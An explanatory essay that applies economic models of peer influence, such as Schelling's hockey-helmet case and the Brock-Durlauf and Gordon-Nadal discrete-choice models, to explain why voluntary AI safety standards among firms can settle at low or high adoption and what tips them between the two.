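# Voluntary AI safety standards under peer influence: when adoption has two stable levels and what moves it from one to the other

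## Why might an industry fail to adopt a safety standard that would last once adopted?

A voluntary safety standard is a published safety practice that no law requires firms to follow. Some firms follow one because it pays for itself. Others wait until their rivals follow it, because it is then worth more to them or costs them less. If enough firms are in that position, an industry can settle with nearly every firm following the standard or with hardly any, under the same technology and costs. Economists and sociologists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, mostly in settings far from artificial intelligence, and the classic example comes from ice hockey. Their models are now relevant to AI companies, which decide for themselves whether to adopt many safety practices.

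### The helmet case

In 1969, a hockey stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head and injured his brain. Most professional players did not wear helmets at the time, and *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with Newsweek's report of their reasons. Bobby Hull of Chicago blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and give opponents an advantage, and others feared ridicule. One unnamed player thought it was foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey was shaken enough to announce that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

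The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in August 1979, but only for newcomers. Anyone who had signed his first professional contract before 1 June 1979 could sign a waiver and play without one. Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) dates the rule to 8 August, lists the players who opted out, and quotes a joint statement by the league and the players' union that 70% of players had worn helmets in the 1978–79 season. The rule gets more credit than it deserves, because most players were wearing helmets before it took effect. Newsweek had predicted that helmets would spread only through fear of injury or through compulsion, but over ten years they went from the exception to a large majority without compulsion.

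The rule stopped new players from playing without helmets, and those who already did gradually retired. According to *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019), ten or fewer remained ten years later, and the last of them, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

After Schelling wrote about hockey helmets, the NHL made them optional again for all players in the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, hoping that television audiences would recognise the stars. Five veterans were still playing without one. The Hockey News' *The NHL's Five Most Memorable Gimmicks from the 1990s* reports that only one more player, Greg Smyth of Calgary, took his helmet off in regular-season games. He played three or ten games without it, depending on the account, and then put it back on. Brett Hull played without a helmet in an all-star game and said afterwards that he would not risk it in a real one.

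### Two stable levels of adoption

In AI, the players are firms, and two groups of them matter here. The first is the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A standard for them might be to have outside evaluators test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, where no law requires it. The second is the much larger group of companies that deploy AI in their own products and operations. One standard for them is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and auditors can certify that a company meets it.

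The *adoption share* (η) is the fraction of firms in the group that follow the standard, from 0 to 1. A firm's *willingness to pay* is what adopting is worth to it when no other firm adopts, before subtracting the cost. This value varies among firms. A hospital supplier with nervous customers may find certification worthwhile even if no other firm has it, while a small advertising firm may never find it worthwhile. Firms between these extremes decide based on what they expect the others to do.

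Where such an industry ends up depends on how the share of firms that would find adoption worthwhile changes with the share that everyone expects to adopt. On a graph with the expected share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, the curve is usually shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat at the left, where only the keenest firms adopt. It climbs steeply in the middle, where many firms are close to indifferent and a small rise in expected adoption persuades many of them to adopt. It flattens again at the right, where almost no level of expected adoption would persuade the remaining firms. The table gives points on one such curve.

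| Share expected to adopt | Share that then adopts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94% |

These figures come from a model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, with peer influence set at 1.5 and private net benefit at -0.1 in the model's units. These settings mean that rivals' adoption matters a good deal to each firm, and that the average firm is slightly worse off adopting the standard when exactly half the others adopt it.

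An *equilibrium* is an adoption share that stays the same when each firm does what is best for itself given that share. On the graph, it is a point where the curve meets the diagonal, along which the expected and resulting shares are equal. The table has three equilibria, at 5%, 60% and 90%.

The three equilibria, at 5%, 60% and 90% adoption, differ in stability. If firms expect 70% adoption, 73% adopt. If they then expect 73%, 77% adopt, then 80%, and the share gradually rises towards 90%. If they expect 50% at the start, the same process gives 45%, 38%, 28%, and eventually about 5%. The equilibria at 5% and 90% are *stable*, because the share returns to them after a small disturbance. The one at 60% is unstable. It is the *tipping share*: adoption grows if firms expect a share above it and shrinks if they expect a share below it. An industry with two stable equilibria under the same conditions,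 one low and one high, is *bistable*.

No firm is making a mistake at either 5% or 90% adoption. At 5%, a firm that adopted alone would usually lose by it, so an industry can stay there even if the standard would last once adopted. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that firms think little of the standard. Adoption may just never have passed 60%, the level above which it would keep rising toward 90%.

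The arithmetic assumes that firms can see what others have done, adjust to it, and easily reverse their own decisions. Schelling called his own equilibria only "potential" because he had not specified the order in which people choose, what they know of each other's choices, or whether they can reverse their own.

Schelling drew essentially this graph, including the diagonal, in 1973. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) traces the history of the idea. Schelling had borrowed the notion of critical mass from physics. In the late 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the model further and applied it to riots and voting. In the 1990s several economists, including Durlauf, took up the equations physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. Brock and Durlauf combined those equations with the standard economic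 theory of choosing between two options, which produced a single equation with up to three solutions. Their decision-makers differ only through a random element in each choice. Gordon and colleagues instead gave each person a fixed willingness to pay. They found that there is always one stable outcome when the ratio of social influence to the standard deviation of willingness to pay across the population is below a critical value, and that two become possible above it.

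### What counts as peer influence

All of this assumes that a rival's adoption makes adopting more attractive. It may do so through a *network externality*, which means that a product or practice is more valuable to its user when others use it too. Schelling's example was citizen's-band radio, which is useless to someone with nobody to talk to, and Gordon and colleagues cite telephone networks and computer operating systems. A safety practice can have the same property. If AI developers report accidents in a common format, each developer's reports become more useful as the others produce more reports to compare them with.

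Even helmets may have worked a little like this. Harold Snepsts, who played 17 seasons mostly bareheaded, told Barry that players began carrying their sticks higher once visors appeared. If so, each player who covered up made the ice more dangerous for those who had not. (Brad Marsh, another holdout, remembered something that cuts the other way. He took far more dirty hits during the months when he wore a helmet himself, and felt safer when he took it off.)

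Firms also imitate each other for reasons that have nothing to do with network externalities:

- **Learning.** A player who believes that helmets slow him down, and who then watches helmeted opponents outskate him, has found out something about helmets. Likewise a firm may read a rival's adoption as a sign that the rival has looked into the standard and found it worthwhile.
- **Reputation.** Vanity and the fear of ridicule belong here. Schelling observed that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for putting on the helmet without which he may not bat. For a firm the pressure may come from customers or insurers, who start to wonder about the one supplier without a certificate.
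- **Shared costs.** Schelling imagined whalers who club together to pay for a lighthouse. The more of them pay, the less each owes. Firms that jointly fund a set of safety tests, or keep the same auditors in business, are in the same position.

From here on, *peer influence* means how much others' adoption raises a firm's gain from adopting. It includes network externalities, reputation and shared costs, because through each a rival's adoption changes what the firm actually gains. It excludes learning, which changes only what the firm expects to gain. A rough test is whether a firm that already knew everything about the standard would still care how many rivals followed it. If not, publishing good evidence about the standard could have the same effect on the firm as widespread adoption by its rivals.

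A firm that adopts a standard to stand out gains less with every rival that also adopts it, so reputation does not always encourage firms to conform. This effect weakens peer influence and can even reverse it.

### Two games that look alike from outside

An industry can also neglect a good standard for a different reason, and two tables show the difference. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to adopt the standard. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order affects which outcomes are equilibria.

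| Assurance game | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets a payoff of 3 by adopting and 2 by not adopting, so A adopts. If B does not adopt, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by not adopting, so A does not adopt either. B faces the same choice. There are two equilibria, one where both firms adopt and one where neither does, and each firm prefers the one where both adopt. With these payoffs, A only needs to believe that B is more likely than not to adopt.

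In a variant of this example, the only change is that a firm that skips the standard while its rival follows it earns 4 instead of 2, perhaps because it ships sooner and takes the rival's customers.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each firm does better by staying out, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is that neither adopts, although both would still prefer the 3 each they would get if both adopted to the 1 each they get when neither does. Confidence in the rival no longer helps, because a firm that was certain its rival would adopt would stay out and get 4.

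In the assurance game, B's adoption raises A's gain from adopting from -1 to +1, so economists call the firms' decisions *complements*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A's gain is -1 whether or not B adopts, so there is no peer influence by the definition just given, even though each firm would like the other to adopt. Decisions are *substitutes* when a rival's adoption makes a firm's own adoption less attractive.

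For policy, Schelling thought the important distinction was between improvements that are "self-enforcing once arrived at" and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. In the first case, people may be stuck at the worse of two equilibria and need only a concerted switch. He also showed that the size of the group can determine which case applies. Suppose the benefit of adopting depends on the number of others who adopt, not their proportion. If enough people leave a population with two equilibria, those who remain face a prisoner's dilemma, because there are too few of them to get past the tipping point.

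The economist Robert H. Frank describes the hockey players' choice as a prisoner's dilemma in a column that the Taipei Times (2005) ran after Schelling won the Nobel prize. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, or intimidates opponents more, and so improves his team's chances. When the others also take off their helmets, the advantage cancels out and everyone faces more risk. That matches the players in 1969 who feared that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. But Frank also writes that players left to themselves "invariably" skate without helmets, whereas by the league's count 70% were wearing them before any rule existed. He adds that players voting in secret ballots almost always favour a helmet rule. Schelling's 1973 article mentions no ballots, only an unnamed player who said that nobody would mind a rule.

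When Steelman asked him about the case in 2005 (*Thomas Schelling*), Schelling called it a good example of people who might wish for someone to compel them to do what they would not do on their own. Such a wish would not show whether the players were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either could have it. In an assurance game, though, the compulsion can end once everyone has switched, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to stay. The 1992–94 seasons, when helmets were optional, come close to testing this. They favour the assurance game, since a real competitive edge from playing without a helmet should have tempted more than one player. They do not prove that players were still influencing each other, because most of the league had by then never played a professional game without a helmet, and habit or concern for their own safety would have been enough to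 keep helmets on.

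## When does the Brock-Durlauf model give one equilibrium and when two?

A two-firm assurance game always has two equilibria, but a whole industry may have only one, even if every firm gains from its rivals' adoption. This is because firms differ, and many would adopt or refuse almost regardless of what the others did. Brock and Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001) works out how strong peer influence must be, relative to those differences, for a second stable level of adoption to appear. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* reports that the article had been cited over two thousand times after twenty years, and lists extensions to choices among several options and to networks of decision-makers who differ from one another.

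### What a firm weighs

Each firm chooses ω, which is 1 if it adopts the standard and -1 if it doesn't. Its payoff is the sum of three parts.

The private part of the payoff is what the standard costs and returns when rivals' choices have no net influence. Brock and Durlauf write it as hω + k. This linear form loses no generality because ω has only two values, and a line fits any two points. Adopting (ω = 1) gives h + k and staying out (ω = -1) gives -h + k. The k cancels and the difference is 2h, so the private net benefit h is half the difference in private payoff between adopting and staying out.

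The social part of a firm's payoff depends on m, the average choice it expects from the others, which runs from -1 (none adopt) to 1 (all adopt). An adoption share η corresponds to m = 2η - 1, so 50% adoption is m = 0 and 60% is m = 0.2. In its simplest form, the social part is Jωm, where J is the strength of peer influence and ω is the firm's own choice, 1 for adopting and -1 for staying out. The firm therefore gets Jm from adopting and -Jm from staying out, a difference of 2Jm.

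The random part covers circumstances specific to the firm, such as an unusually nervous customer or a team that already does most of the paperwork. Each firm knows its own circumstances, while everyone else knows only their distribution. Lasting differences in what firms would pay have to be modeled separately.

Invented dollar amounts make the running example easier to follow. Let one unit of payoff be $100,000 and let the choice precision β be 1. Then the peer influence of 1.5 is J = $150,000, and the private net benefit of -0.1 is h = -$10,000. The average firm loses $320,000 by adopting if no rival adopts, loses $20,000 if half do, and gains $280,000 if all do. The payoff from adopting therefore rises by K = 4J = $600,000 between no rivals adopting and all of them adopting.

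The social part can take a second form, in which firms lose utility by standing out: -(J/2)(ω - m)². Multiplying out the square gives Jωm - (J/2)(1 + m²), because ω² is 1 whichever way the firm chooses. The second term does not depend on ω, so it cannot affect the choice. Suppose J = 1.5 and a firm expects 60% adoption, so that m = 0.2. Under the first, proportional form, it gets 0.3 from adopting and -0.3 from staying out. Under the conformity form, it gets -0.48 and -1.08. The gap is 0.6 both times, so the firm makes the same choice. The two forms therefore predict the same adoption but give different levels of well-being, and Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, warns that welfare conclusions are especially sensitive to such choices of form.

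### From payoffs to one equation

A firm adopts if the average gain, 2h + 2Jm, plus its own random gain is above zero. To turn this into a probability, Brock and Durlauf assume that the random gain follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. The probability that a firm adopts is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(-2β(h + Jm))).

The choice precision β determines how much the average gain affects firms' decisions. When β is near zero, the random part of the gain outweighs the average and about half the firms adopt whatever the average is, while almost every firm does what is better on average if β is very large. The standard deviation of the random gain is 1.814/β, which is $181,400 in the money example.

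For the running example, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + e^(3.2 - 6η)), where η is the adoption share that firms expect. If they expect 25%, the average firm would lose $170,000 by adopting, but 15% of firms still adopt because their own circumstances favour it.

That still leaves the question of what firms expect. The model assumes *rational expectations*, which means that their shared expectation turns out to be right. A fraction P of firms choose 1 and the rest choose -1, so the average choice is 2P - 1. Some algebra turns that into tanh(βh + βJm), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that climbs from -1 to 1. If the expected m and the resulting m are to be the same number, then

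m = tanh(βh + βJm).

Every solution of this equation is an equilibrium. Strictly, m is an expected average, but in a large population the actual average will be very close to it.

In *A Framework for the Study of Individual Behavior and Social Interactions*, Durlauf concedes that assuming rational expectations is controversial but gives two reasons for doing so. First, people who start with wrong beliefs and learn from experience often end up at the same equilibria. Second, the interesting behaviour comes from the feedback between individuals and the group, which would exist even if people formed their beliefs more crudely. Both reasons seem fair for an industry that has had years to settle, but they are weaker for a standard published last month, when firms have little to base an expectation on.

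### Peer influence has to exceed a threshold

At least one equilibrium exists (Brock and Durlauf, Proposition 1). If firms expect nobody to adopt, some adopt anyway, so the curve of resulting adoption against expected adoption starts above the diagonal. If they expect everyone to adopt, some still refuse, so the curve ends below the diagonal. Because the curve is unbroken, it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and that crossing is an equilibrium because resulting adoption equals expected adoption there.

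Proposition 2 gives the number of equilibria, which are the points where the curve crosses the diagonal. A second stable equilibrium requires three crossings, and the curve must be steeper than the diagonal at the middle one. The curve's slope is βJ(1 - m²), where m is the resulting average choice. The slope is at most βJ, which it reaches when adoption is evenly split (m = 0). So if βJ is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and there is exactly one equilibrium.

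When firms are evenly split, a rise of one percentage point in expected adoption raises actual adoption by βJ points. If βJ is 1.5, actual adoption rises by more than expected adoption did and the increase keeps growing, whereas if βJ is 0.8, actual adoption rises by less and the increase fades.

For βJ to exceed 1, the value to a firm of a full switch by all its rivals, K, must exceed 4/β, or about 2.2 standard deviations of the random gain. In the example, K is $600,000, which is above the threshold of $400,000.

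With βJ = 0.8 and βh still at -0.1, a full switch is worth only $320,000, and the single equilibrium is at about 30% adoption, compared with 45% if there were no peer influence. The average firm is only slightly against the standard, but each refusal makes the next a little more likely, so a shortfall of 5 points from an even split grows to 20. Peer influence can therefore matter a good deal even below the threshold. However, an industry at 30% for this reason has no equilibrium with higher adoption to move to, so a temporary campaign would have no lasting effect.

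### The private term has to be small enough

Strong peer influence is necessary for two stable levels but does not guarantee them. There is only one stable level if the standard is so expensive that hardly any firm adopts it whatever the others do, or so profitable that nearly all do.

With h = 0 and βJ = 1.5, the stable equilibria are at 7% and 93%, and the tipping share is exactly 50%. As h becomes negative, any given expected level of adoption leads to less actual adoption, so the high equilibrium moves down and the tipping share moves up. At βh = -0.1, they are at 90% and 60%. If h keeps falling, the high equilibrium and the tipping share meet and disappear, leaving only the low equilibrium.

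Proposition 2 states that there is a limit on |βh|, which depends on βJ, but it gives no formula. One is not hard to find. Write b for βJ. At the moment when the two equilibria merge, the curve just touches the diagonal, so two things are true at once:

1. The curve and the diagonal have the same slope, so b(1 - m²) = 1. The merger happens on the high side when h is negative, so m is the positive root, √(1 - 1/b).
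2. The curve and the diagonal have the same height, so m = tanh(βh + bm). Applying the inverse function, artanh, to both sides gives βh = artanh(m) - bm.

Putting the first result into the second gives the limit. Two stable equilibria exist only if

|βh| < √(b(b - 1)) - artanh√(1 - 1/b).

Physicists use the same formula for magnets in which every atom acts equally on every other. There, the limit is the strength of the outside magnetic field at which a magnet can no longer stay pointing opposite to the field. For b = 9/4, the formula above gives 0.7146, the same value that Loscar, Ferrero and colleagues (2008) calculate in *Non-equilibrium Characterization of Spinodal Points using Short Time Dynamics*. For b = 1.5, the limit is 0.208.

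| Peer influence, βJ | Largest \|βh\| with two stable equilibria | Share adopting when firms expect 50% must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 49% and 51% |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 47% and 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 26% and 74% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 7% and 93% |

The last column expresses the limit as the share of firms that would adopt if they expected exactly half to do so. In the running example, that share is 45%. If βJ is only slightly above 1, an industry can have two stable levels only when the share is almost exactly half, so evidence that βJ is slightly above 1 would be weak evidence of two stable levels. If βJ is 2 or 3, an industry can have two stable levels even when the share is quite far from half.

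Proposition 2 also establishes that if h is negative, meaning the standard costs more than it returns at even adoption, one solution has negative m and the other two have positive m. The tipping share is therefore always above one half. With βJ = 1.5, it lies between 50% and 79%, and the two upper equilibria merge at 79%.

A high and slowly declining adoption share is poor evidence that a standard is secure, because adoption may stay high for a long time after an industry crosses the limit. Suppose adoption is at 90% and costs rise until βh is -0.22, slightly past the limit. The high equilibrium no longer exists, but the curve still runs very close to the diagonal around 79%, so adoption falls slowly there. If firms keep responding to the last observed share, adoption is 80% after ten rounds, 76% after twenty, 58% after thirty and 7% after thirty-five. Loscar and colleagues saw a similar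 delay when they simulated 1.6 million magnetic atoms exactly at the limit. The magnet stayed near its old state for some time before leaving it.

### Which levels persist

Proposition 4 tests whether an equilibrium is stable by letting firms update *myopically*, meaning that in each round every firm expects the others to do what they did in the previous round. The table shows how adoption changes when it starts at 55% and at 65%, on either side of the tipping share. The last column also starts at 65%, but with the weaker peer influence.

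| Round | βJ = 1.5, from 55% | βJ = 1.5, from 65% | βJ = 0.8, from 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 49% | 69% | 51% |
| 3 | 43% | 72% | 45% |
| 4 | 35% | 76% | 41% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% | 38% |
| 6 | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| 8 | 7% | 87% | 33% |
| 10 | 5% | 89% | 32% |

An adoption level *persists* if myopic updating restores it after a small shock, which depends on the slope of the curve at that point. At the 5% equilibrium the slope is 0.30, so a one-point disturbance shrinks to 0.3 points after one round and 0.09 after two. At 90% the slope is 0.54, so the return is slower. At 60% the slope is 1.44, so any disturbance grows. By Proposition 4, a single equilibrium is stable, and when there are three, the outer two are stable and the middle one is not.

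Adoption at 90% recovers from a sudden loss of 25 percentage points but not from a loss of 35. The model does not set the length of a round, so ten rounds could take thirty years for a certificate that firms renew every three years.

The model alone does not determine which of the two stable levels an industry will reach. Durlauf explains that if people mostly want to do what others do, an observer can predict that they will behave alike but not what they will do. Under myopic updating, the industry's starting point determines which level it reaches, and that starting point is set outside the model by history, an announcement, a rule, or an accident that made the news. High and low adoption are therefore equally poor guides to the private net benefit.

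### What the result rests on

The logistic curve is the least worrying assumption. Durlauf and *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* both note that the qualitative results don't need it, and Volpe replaces it with any smooth distribution symmetric around zero. The steepest slope of the curve is K multiplied by the density of the random gain at its peak, so when more firms are close to indifferent, less peer influence is needed to produce two levels. The threshold is 2.2 standard deviations for the logistic distribution, as above, and 2.5 for the normal distribution. The exact figures of 5%, 60% and 90% depend on the logistic form, so they are only illustrative.

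The model also needs many firms. Differences between individual firms average out only in a large population, which keeps the share that adopts close to the share that firms expected. Among five firms, each decision moves the share by 20 percentage points. A large population also makes it plausible that firms know only the distribution of each other's circumstances. Volpe interprets this ignorance in two ways. People may choose at the same moment or in a crowd too big to follow, or they may respond to a norm, meaning the behaviour of a typical member, and ignore individual departures from it. The second interpretation could also apply to a small group, but it is a psychological claim that would need its own evidence.

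In the model, every firm responds to the average of all the others, but in practice a firm may know about only two or three. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) studies players who each respond to a small random sample of others. Its two-action example has only one equilibrium with samples of up to three, however precise the choices, and can have several with larger samples. The running example behaves the same way. A firm that looks at a single rival adopts with probability 94% if the rival has adopted and 4% if not. Averaging these turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line that crosses the diagonal once, at 41%. The only equilibrium is at 25% with samples of two and 12% with samples of three. With samples of ten, a second stable level returns, at a little over 85%. Two stable levels therefore require firms to know reasonably well what the industry as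 a whole is doing, which they could learn from a public register of certified firms but not from private audits.

Watching a fixed set of rivals, such as those in the same country, is different from sampling a few at random. If each firm's expectations of the rivals it watches are accurate and their total influence on it is still J, every solution of m = tanh(βh + βJm) is still an equilibrium, because a firm whose rivals adopt at the average rate is in the same position as one that watches everybody. Uneven equilibria may also exist, with high adoption in one cluster of firms and low adoption in another, but adoption in any cluster cannot lie outside the range between the two original stable levels.

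Equal influence is a stronger assumption, as Durlauf acknowledges, because one member may count far more than the rest and act as a leader. Volpe drops the assumption. He sorts people into types and lets the influence of one type on another vary in strength and be positive or negative. In data from Tennessee classrooms and a deworming programme in Kenya, he finds that children conform more to peers like themselves.

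Two of his theoretical results bear on safety standards. If influence runs only one way, say from large developers to small ones, there is a single stable equilibrium however strong the influence is, because no feedback amplifies the original change. If small developers copy a leader that wants to stand out from them, adoption may never settle at any level, because the leader loses its reason to adopt once the others follow.

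Peer influence in the model is also proportional to the adoption share, so going from 10% to 20% adds as much to a firm's gain as going from 80% to 90%. Blume, Brock and colleagues, in a chapter on the econometrics of social interactions, complain that researchers too often assume this without reflection. Their example is people who hear about a welfare programme from their neighbours. One informed neighbour is enough, so the percentage of neighbours using the programme is probably the wrong measure. Safety standards could depart from proportionality in either direction. A single certified competitor may be enough to start customers asking questions, whereas a common format for accident reports may be worth little until most firms use it. How peer influence varies with the adoption share affects whether there is a tipping share and where it lies.

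The model assumes that the random terms are independent across firms, so one firm's unusual circumstances don't help predict another's. A serious accident or a rumour of legislation violates this assumption because it changes every firm's calculation at the same time. Such an event acts like a temporary change in h. Its effect does not average out in a large industry, as the differences between individual firms do, so it could move adoption across the tipping share without anyone planning it.

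Finally, the choice is yes or no. Durlauf compares this with a model in which people choose an amount, such as how much to spend on testing, and aim for h plus J times the average amount that others choose. The average is then h/(1 - J), a single value. With J = 0.8, peer influence multiplies the private motive by five, but it never creates a second equilibrium, because the response is a straight line with no steep middle section. The yes-or-no version fits a certificate well, since a company either has one or doesn't. It is a poorer fit for a published promise to test models before release if firms can keep that promise with anything from a day to several months of work.

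## How do differences between firms change the result?

In Brock and Durlauf's model, each firm draws new circumstances every time it chooses, so a firm that adopts this year may drop the standard next year for no lasting reason. Most of the differences that matter to a safety standard last longer than that, such as the kind of customers a firm has or whether it employs a compliance team. Gordon and colleagues therefore give firm i a willingness to pay, H_i, that never changes. If adopting costs P and a share η of the industry adopts, the firm's gain from adopting is

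H_i + Kη - P,

and it adopts if that is positive. (They write J for what is K here.) P is the same for every firm, but this loses nothing, because only the difference between H_i and P affects the choice. An unusually high cost can count as an unusually low willingness to pay.

In the running example, the average firm loses $320,000 by adopting alone, K is $600,000, and the standard deviation of willingness to pay, σ, is $181,400. An average firm therefore adopts once 53% of the others do. A firm whose willingness to pay is one standard deviation above average adopts once 23% do, and a firm one standard deviation below average adopts once 84% do. About 4% of firms adopt even if nobody else does, and about 6% never adopt.

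### Fixed differences and redrawn ones

These are the same 4% and 94% that Brock and Durlauf's equation gives for expected adoption of none and all. Gordon and colleagues list three conditions under which the two models agree on the adoption share, and say that they agree essentially only then:

1. The probability of adopting in the redrawn model must follow the same curve as the distribution of fixed willingness to pay.
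2. Firms in the redrawn model must reach equilibrium by repeatedly making their best choice, each time expecting the others to do what they did last time.
3. The population must be infinite, so that chance variation in the adoption share disappears.

Even then, the models differ in whether the same firms follow the standard each year. In an industry of 1,000 firms at the low equilibrium, about 50 follow it. If willingness to pay is fixed, these are the same 50 every year. If firms redraw it each year, only two or three of this year's 50 will be among next year's. Somebody who watched a single firm for decades could then work out the industry's adoption share, but would learn only about that firm if willingness to pay were fixed.

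Fixed differences seem to fit a certificate better, because it takes months of work and lasts for years. Real firms probably have both kinds of difference, and Gordon and colleagues left that mixture to later work.

### Where the threshold comes from

If firms expect adoption to be one percentage point higher, adopting becomes worth $6,000 more to each of them. Firms switch if they were less than $6,000 short of finding adoption worthwhile. Where these shortfalls are most closely clustered, 1.5% of firms fall within a $6,000 range, so Brock and Durlauf's curve has a slope of 1.5 at its steepest.

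The general argument has the same steps. Rescale the distribution of willingness to pay so that its standard deviation is 1, and let f be its height at the firms that are just undecided. The slope of the curve of resulting adoption against expected adoption is then f × K/σ. Two stable levels require a slope above 1 somewhere. Since f is largest at the peak of the distribution, they are possible only if

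K/σ > 1/f, with f measured at the peak.

For the logistic distribution the peak height is 0.453, so K/σ must exceed 2.21 for adoption to have two stable levels. This is equivalent to βJ > 1, because K = 4J and σ = 1.814/β, so K/σ is 2.21 times βJ. In the example, K/σ is 3.31.

The threshold depends on the distribution. In the last column below, the average, spread and peer influence are the same as in the example, and only the shape of the distribution differs.

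| Distribution of willingness to pay | Peak height f | K/σ must exceed | Equilibria in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 5%, 56% and 92% |
| Logistic | 0.45 | 2.21 | 5%, 60% and 90% |
| Normal | 0.40 | 2.51 | 6%, 65% and 86% |
| Uniform (no peak) | 0.29 | 3.46 | 0% only |

Firms are more easily trapped at low adoption when many of them need to see nearly the same level of adoption before they join. Almost all of them stay out while adoption is below that level, then join together once it rises far enough. When the levels firms need are spread evenly, each small rise in adoption brings in only a few more.

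The uniform distribution is a degenerate case. Its density is constant across its range, so the curve is a straight line until it reaches 0% or 100%. Above the threshold, the line is steeper than the diagonal, and if there are two stable levels, they are 0% and 100% adoption. At the threshold, 3.46, the line can coincide with the diagonal, making every adoption share an equilibrium. The example is just below the threshold. If its firms respond to the last observed share, adoption that starts at 90% drops to 85% in the first round, is just below 50% after ten rounds and takes nearly forty to reach zero.

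The standard deviation alone can be badly misleading when a few firms value the standard far more than the rest. Suppose that five firms in every hundred value it at $10 million more than the others do. The industry still has stable levels at 13% and 91%, because the other 95 firms are as bunched as before. But the standard deviation rises to about $2.2 million and K/σ falls to 0.27, so anyone who used the logistic distribution's threshold of 2.21 would wrongly rule out a trap. The formula gives the right answer if it is used with the actual distribution, which has a very high peak once rescaled. AI companies range from start-ups to some of the largest firms in the world, so this could easily happen with real data.

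### A map of the possible outcomes

Gordon and colleagues summarise the model in a map called a phase diagram. The horizontal axis is K/σ. The vertical axis is (H - P)/σ, where H is the average willingness to pay, so it shows the average firm's gain from adopting alone, in standard deviations. Two stable equilibria exist inside a wedge that widens to the right and slopes downwards. For the logistic distribution, the wedge's tip is at K/σ = 2.21 and (H - P)/σ = -1.10, so the average firm there would lose by adopting alone. Above the wedge there is only high adoption, and below it only low adoption. To the left of the tip, adoption changes smoothly between the two.

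The running example lies inside the wedge, nearer the lower edge. The industry reaches that edge if the cost of the standard rises by $21,500 per firm. Adoption at the high equilibrium has by then fallen to 79%, and when that equilibrium disappears, adoption drops to 4%. The industry reaches the upper edge if the cost instead falls by $61,500 per firm. Adoption at the low equilibrium has by then risen to 21%, and when that equilibrium disappears, adoption jumps to 96%.

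When the cost is between the edges, an industry keeps whichever adoption level it already has. A cost increase of $21,500 could therefore end high adoption, and restoring it would then take a cut of $83,000. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*, and *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) notes that physicists first proposed this model to explain it in disordered magnets.

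The range of costs with two stable adoption levels widens as K rises, because peer influence is worth more to a firm when more of its rivals adopt. Raising K by $10,000 gives an undecided firm an extra $7,900 at 79% adoption, but only $2,100 at 21%. The highest cost at which the high equilibrium exists therefore rises by about $7,900, while the cost below which the low one disappears rises by only $2,100.

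Gordon and colleagues show that, for any smooth distribution with one peak, the gap between the two levels widens quickly just past the tip of the wedge, while the range of costs that allows both widens slowly. In the example, when K is 10% above the threshold, no adoption share between 35% and 65% is stable, yet both levels exist only within an $8,200 range of costs. A small change in cost could therefore change adoption in such an industry a lot.

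Whoever sets the price of a standard may also push an industry towards the point where high adoption collapses. In *Entanglement between Demand and Supply in Markets with Bandwagon Goods*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2012) modelled the same customers buying from a single seller who knows how their willingness to pay is distributed. When serving a large share of the market is most profitable, the seller's best price is usually just below the one at which high demand disappears. A small unforeseen drop in willingness to pay can then make demand collapse. A certifier with no competitors would have the same incentive to price close to that point, though competition between auditors should weaken it.

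### More diversity removes both extremes

Doubling the spread in the example, with the average and K unchanged, halves βJ to 0.75 and βh to -0.05. This leaves one equilibrium, at about 40% adoption.

| Spread, σ | K/σ | Stable levels | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,700 | 6.62 | 0.2% and 99.6% | 55% |
| $181,400 | 3.31 | 5% and 90% | 60% |
| $227,000 | 2.65 | 12% | none |
| $272,000 | 2.21 | 23% | none |
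| $363,000 | 1.65 | 40% | none |

With the doubled spread, 17% of firms adopt even if they expect nobody else to, up from 4%. That is enough to draw in others, so the industry can no longer get stuck at 5% adoption. But 20% of firms now refuse even if everyone else adopts, up from 6%. Their refusal discourages others, so the industry can no longer settle at near-universal adoption either.

In an industry that starts at 90% adoption, the high equilibrium falls to 73% as the spread between firms grows. When the spread is about 19% above its original value, that equilibrium disappears and adoption drops abruptly to 10%, the only level left, although K/σ is still 2.79, well above 2.21. Increasing the spread further raises adoption again, but only slowly.

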